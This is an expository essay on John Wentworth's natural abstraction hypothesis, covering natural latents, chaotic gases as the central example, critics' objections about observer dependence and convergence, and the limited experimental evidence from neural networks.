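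- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The unknown bias of a die does this for two sets of rolls.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. The colour of a bicycle does this for two patches of a photograph, since either patch is enough to identify the colour.

When there are more than two parts, they must all be independent given Λ, and each must determine Λ. The parity of a string of bits fails the redundancy condition because no single bit determines it. It also fails mediation, since someone who knows the parity and all but one of the bits can work out the last.

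The answer can change with the choice of parts. If X₁ and X₂ are complete snapshots of the string, taken far apart in time, parity meets both conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner had made a similar criticism of all Wentworth's earlier definitions. The positions of two particles that are always on the same side of a line share information, but that redundancy can disappear if a physicist describes them by their centre of mass and separation instead. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a physicist to use.

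The paper's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may use different latent variables, but each latent must satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet each determines Alice's latent. Two independent variables can both determine the same quantity only if that quantity is constant, so Bob's latent must already determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

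Unlike the earlier results, this one has error bounds for finite systems. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell work through the case of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

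A translation that exists may still be impractical to compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message without losing any information, yet nobody can feasibly recover the original. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their theorem guarantees translation only in principle, and that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

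They also state that natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. An exact one exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. For a gas, they argue that any moderately sized chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and that "due to chaos" the details of well-separated chunks should be roughly independent given that temperature. They present this as an intuitive example and do not prove it. The chaos argument is therefore a reason to expect the theorem to apply to a gas, but the theorem does not independently support the chaos argument.

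Another of their examples comes closer to a general version of the 2021 post's argument. Suppose that, after some number of steps, one part of a system's state has almost certainly stayed the same and the dynamics have thoroughly scrambled the rest. The unchanged part should then be an approximate natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. This requires no infinite limit, but it assumes this division of the system, which Wentworth originally wanted chaos to explain.

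Redundancy limits the size of the summary. An exact natural latent over a million chunks of gas can contain no more information than any one chunk, because each chunk determines it. It is therefore much shorter than a list of every chunk's state, but it could still be far longer than the three numbers in the ideal gas model.

In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, Wentworth still uses the chaotic gas as a standard example of a natural abstraction. He suggests that natural latents may be the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and lists several questions they leave open. For example, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that belong in a gas law, but they reveal little about what the law is.

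## Does the argument reach everyday concepts and other minds?

The gas is also the best case for the claim that very different minds will settle on the same summaries. Nate Soares, who found Wentworth's mathematics disappointing, shares the hope behind it and explains that hope with a single particle. Imagine numbering the particles in a box of ideal gas, measuring them as precisely as possible, and trying to predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time later. Someone with near-perfect measurements and enough computing power could simulate every collision. Everyone else has to fall back on the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that the energy of the gas implies. For helium, each component of the particle's velocity then has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

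2E/(3Nm),

where E is the total energy, N the number of atoms and m the mass of one atom. At room temperature the standard deviation is about 780 metres per second.

Extra intelligence doesn't improve on this prediction. Soares describes a "vast barren plateau" between it and a perfect simulation, with no "double-energy" for a cleverer mind to discover. Some rough arithmetic supports him. Helium atoms at ordinary pressure collide several billion times a second and, by the formula for the row of billiard balls, each collision multiplies an error in direction by more than a hundred. A superintelligence that knew every direction to 30 decimal places would lose track of the particle after about 15 collisions, or a few nanoseconds. Another 30 decimal places would add only a few more nanoseconds, and quantum mechanics rules out anything like that precision.

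AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the point to people, on the grounds that no amount of intelligence seems enough to predict some facts about human brains either. That may well be true, but the gas is much better evidence for the plateau than the brain is, because a brain keeps some memories for decades and a cleverer observer could still find a great deal of useful information in it.

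Soares's example limits every mind's predictions equally, but it doesn't determine how a mind represents the energy. One mind might track temperature instead, and another might never represent either as a separate quantity. Wentworth accepted this in 2021, when he told a reader that aliens with a radically different physics would still have the conservation of energy built into their predictions, though perhaps only implicitly. He also said that information at a distance, like energy conservation, is more a property of the universe than of the observer.

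### What an observer can measure

Martín Soto questioned that last claim in a conversation with Wentworth that Soto published in 2024. He suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed. The particle's later position is part of the later state of the gas, and pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything that a realistic earlier measurement reveals about that state. Soto objected that pressure doesn't help predict where one particle is. Both are right, because a summary can contain numbers that a particular question doesn't need. Volume is enough for predicting the particle's position, while its velocity in Soares's example depends on temperature. An observer's goals can shrink the set of numbers worth tracking but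 can't add to it. As Wentworth put it, "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track", where a macrostate is a large-scale description that fits many detailed states.

Better instruments can add to the list. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense and possibly on what the observer is trying to predict.

This concession barely weakens Wentworth's argument for a gas that has had time to mix, because observers with good and bad instruments become limited to the same predictions within nanoseconds of each other. It weakens the argument more for solids, since a scratch too small to see can stay on a car door for years, and an observer with a microscope can predict things that an observer without one can't. Chaos supports the claim that observers converge, and differences between their instruments matter more where there is little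 chaos.

*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay criticising several theories of convergence, argues that even the ideal gas example depends on an observer, because getting from molecules to temperature means choosing which microscopic differences to ignore. Limited precision settles much of that choice, as it does with the physicists' grid over possible states. The essay also points out that temperature is mean kinetic energy in an ideal gas but something quite different in a solid or in radiation. This makes it hard to define temperature by its microscopic parts, but it is less of a problem for Wentworth, because an observer can use temperature to predict which way heat will flow between two objects, whatever they are made of.

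Soto then asked why observer dependence didn't worry Wentworth, who hoped to find natural abstractions inside an AI and use them to redirect its goals. The AI might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles", and its concepts might change to match. Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. For example, if players learn how to win a game only near the end, they benefit from gathering resources and information useful for almost any goal. Minds shaped by such goals learn many abstractions and can pick up others when they need them. He expected that he could understand the squiggles once he paid attention to them, and that a capable AI would probably already track the general properties of humans.

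Soto explained how this might work. People can't see infrared, but they can build a thermal camera, so their starting senses matter less as they become more capable. Soto found the expectation reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument for it. After this exchange, the claim of convergence is mostly about what capable minds could learn. It remains open whether they will already be using the same concepts when someone looks inside them.

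### Minds with different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost always because the minds are similar. They need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. In the essay's example, two agents play a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels by moving a cursor and flipping the pixel beneath it. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. If both have little memory, the first will probably learn to divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle. An agent with plenty of memory could store an instruction for every pixel and form no abstraction.

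This is a good example of goals shaping concepts, but the grid has no chaos. A pixel keeps its colour until the agent flips it, so all 36 bits last indefinitely, and the agent's only reasons to ignore any of them are its goal and its memory. A commenter on the 2021 post had asked what a system with no small abstractions would be like, and was told that every piece of information about its large-scale state would always be relevant to predictions. That is true of this grid. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that concepts converge in every possible world, but not to the claim that chaos makes them converge in ours.

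In his reply to the essay, Wentworth agreed that minds need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions. He thought different senses only raise the level of ability they need before they converge. He did not accept that they need similar goals or constraints, and said that if minds failed to converge because these differed, it would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he added that the goals and the environment must reward fairly general abilities, and that the minds must actually acquire them. Less capable minds should use a subset of the same abstractions.

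The condition about general ability makes the prediction harder to test. If two agents fail to converge, a defender can say that they weren't general enough, unless both sides agreed beforehand how to measure generality. An agent may also be "able to learn" a concept only with great effort. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where to find nectar. Bees understand the dance without any research, but people needed years of study.

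Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to form a distinct set, not a continuum from which minds choose freely. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that none of his theorems rules out such a continuum. For example, one mind might track a gear's speed ω and its temperature T separately, while another tracked only a mixture aω + bT. Varying a and b would give an endless family of slightly different concepts.

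### Gears, windows and accurate documents

Most everyday concepts are not conserved quantities. Like the gear's speed, they are useful only over a limited range. Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether the world has separate levels of abstraction or whether one level shades into the next. If the levels are separate, minds that work at roughly human scale should find the same levels. If they shade into each other, two minds interested in slightly different distances could reasonably define their concepts differently.

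Soares hopes that the gas example carries over approximately to everyday concepts. Formulas from statistical mechanics are useful even though the universe is far from equilibrium, so perhaps "tree" and "window" are less exact versions of the same kind of concept as "energy". But he couldn't see how to extend the argument from gases to these concepts. He understood Wentworth to be defining "window" roughly as what someone who forgot everything about one window could still work out about it from the others. This looks circular, because that person would already have to know which things are windows.

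The circularity need not be fatal, because statistical methods for finding clusters can start from a rough guess at the groups, work out what each group has in common, and use that to improve the guess. In the comments on *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth's progress report, a reader asked whether an AI's safety might depend on unnatural details such as whether a palm counts as a tree. The reply was that a natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its centre and spread, and not a line around it. The reader answered that even the centre and spread vary somewhat with the training data, and that small variations could change many decisions about borderline cases. Whichever view is right, this explanation does not rely on chaos. Clustering can explain how a mind finds "tree", but a separate argument has to show why different minds would measure similarity in the same way.

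Some concepts are even further from physics. A commenter on the 2021 post gave the example of a sheet of paper with writing on it. Wentworth's framework applies easily to the sheet's weight, or to which part of the page has the most ink, but less easily to whether the writing is "humorous" or "accurate". If the document describes an ancient event for which hardly any other evidence survives, even an expert historian may be unable to make anything in the future depend predictably on whether it is accurate. The number of letters in the document is easy to count and could affect the future, yet people still consider "accurate" a good concept.

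Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems "definitely does not get us all human abstractions", but maintained that the wider account does. In that account, an abstraction summarises information relevant far away. The account has to include models of models, and of other people's models, to handle concepts such as "accurate" or "unpredictable". For example, "this tree is 8 metres tall" describes the tree as it appears in someone's model of the world, while "this tree's height next year is unpredictable" describes how well the model matches the tree.

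The wider account seems to fit the historian's document. If the document is accurate, the historian should change many other beliefs, such as who won the battle or why a town was later abandoned. "Accurate" summarises what the document contributes to all of those beliefs, even if nobody can ever check its accuracy. But "far away" now refers to distance in a network of beliefs. Physics determines which measurements of the gas stop being useful, whereas the historian's network depends on what the historian already believes and wants to know. A mind with a different network might need a different summary. Wentworth's fallback covers more concepts than the chaos argument, but it lacks the gas example's main advantage, a reason for convergence that lies outside the minds themselves.

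### Genes, locked doors and repairs

Another commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that noise doesn't wipe away a person's genes, because cells copy them digitally, and that genes can have almost any effect. People also protect things, so an object that would soon go missing in the street can stay in a locked house for decades. A reply in the thread said that genes and agency are both perfectly good abstractions, because an abstraction can summarise just a small part of a system, even though some, like temperature, describe the whole.

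That is true, but it is copying and repair that explain why these parts escape the noise. Suppose a machine stores one bit, which has a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step. If the machine keeps several copies instead and resets them all to the majority value after each step, the bit lasts much longer.

| Copies | Chance of losing the bit's value at each step | Chance that it is right after 100 steps |
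|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The majority at one step almost always equals the majority at the next. This is the kind of near-exact constraint that carries information in the Telephone Theorem, so error correction is compatible with Wentworth's later theory.

Repair fits less well with the picture in the 2021 post, where a system's dynamics conserve a few quantities and chaos destroys the rest. A repair turns both 001 and 000 into 000, so the copies no longer show whether there was an error. The frictionless billiard table can't do this, because its reversible laws never turn two different states into the same one. A machine that repairs itself has to pass the missing information to its surroundings, usually as heat, and needs a supply of energy to keep going, which living things get from food or sunlight. The argument still holds for an isolated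 box, but it is a poor guide to a planet full of things that use energy to preserve information.

Repair also weakens the claim that summaries are short. Roughly one letter in a hundred million of human DNA changes per generation, so along a single line of descent a given letter has about a 99.999 per cent chance of lasting a thousand generations. A genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. That is tiny compared with a description of the 10<sup>28</sup> or so atoms in a body, but far longer than the three numbers that describe a gas. The chemistry of copying also works for an enormous range of sequences, so an observer can't deduce which sequence survived from a list of conserved quantities.

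With locked doors, what survives depends on what people want. Knowing what a homeowner values, for example, helps predict what will still be in the house in ten years. So even a very alien observer has a reason to form some concept of human wants, which is closer to what Wentworth needs for alignment than anything in the gas example. But the observer needs only enough of the concept to predict what people do, and that may leave out much of what they care about.

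### What the experiments have found

Few experiments have tested the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's first plan, in 2021, was to study complicated systems through linear approximations, which treat a system as simple within a small region of its possible states. The plan failed because chaotic paths leave that region and later return close to where they started, so we can't tell from the region alone which information will last over the whole path.

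In *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth mentions two experiments that he had not written up. With Jeffery Andrade, he tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, but this "basically did not work". The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. He also looked for "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network, which "worked quite well".

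Wentworth describes what appears to be the second experiment in a separate comment. The network turns a list of numbers into a picture, and he measured how much each part of the picture changed when he changed the numbers slightly. When two networks trained on the same data produced nearly the same picture, roughly the same small changes to it were possible in both. Within one network, patches that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few combinations of numbers, and were otherwise roughly independent. He called this "rough heuristic testing" and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

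The results are encouraging for the idea that a few shared factors connect distant parts of a system. They are not evidence about chaos, because the method was a local linear approximation, and Wentworth had already found that such approximations can't show what chaos destroys. The Game of Life would be a better test, because it has no obvious equivalent of energy but still contains recognisable objects, such as gliders, that keep their shape as they cross the grid. The method failed there, but without a write-up, others can't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or only the calculation.

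In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found the lack of major experiments worrying, since Wentworth had seemed optimistic three times in 2021 about running some soon. They sketched an experiment in which a computer would search images of handwritten digits for the smallest summary that made the pixels independent of one another. Researchers would then check whether the summary recorded the digit and the handwriting style. They acknowledged serious problems with the design. No direct test of the chaos argument seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 either.

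The indirect evidence is mixed and comes mostly from comparing neural networks. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite studies in which different image networks learned similar features, but also one from 2023 in which networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

Classifiers and people can also agree on labels while using different concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image classifiers that recognise an apple as reliably as people do, but label it a toaster with high confidence when someone adds a faint pattern that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers when they saw the same image at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that it looked like a snowy mountain.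 The more human-like concepts depended on how the researchers built and trained the network, and ordinary photographs weren't enough to produce them.

Networks may also agree because people chose their data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that even a dataset combining photographs, medical scans and protein structures records the world as human instruments and theories present it. A commenter on that essay reported mixed results. Their system learned concepts that carried over to unfamiliar novels only when its training text was too large to memorise, so convergence was not automatic. But shuffling the order of events in the data removed 95 per cent of the signal, which suggests that the system had learned something about how events follow one another. Researchers could test how much of this agreement comes from the world by training networks with different goals on data from the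 same chaotic system, recorded by very different instruments, and checking which quantities all the networks learn to track.
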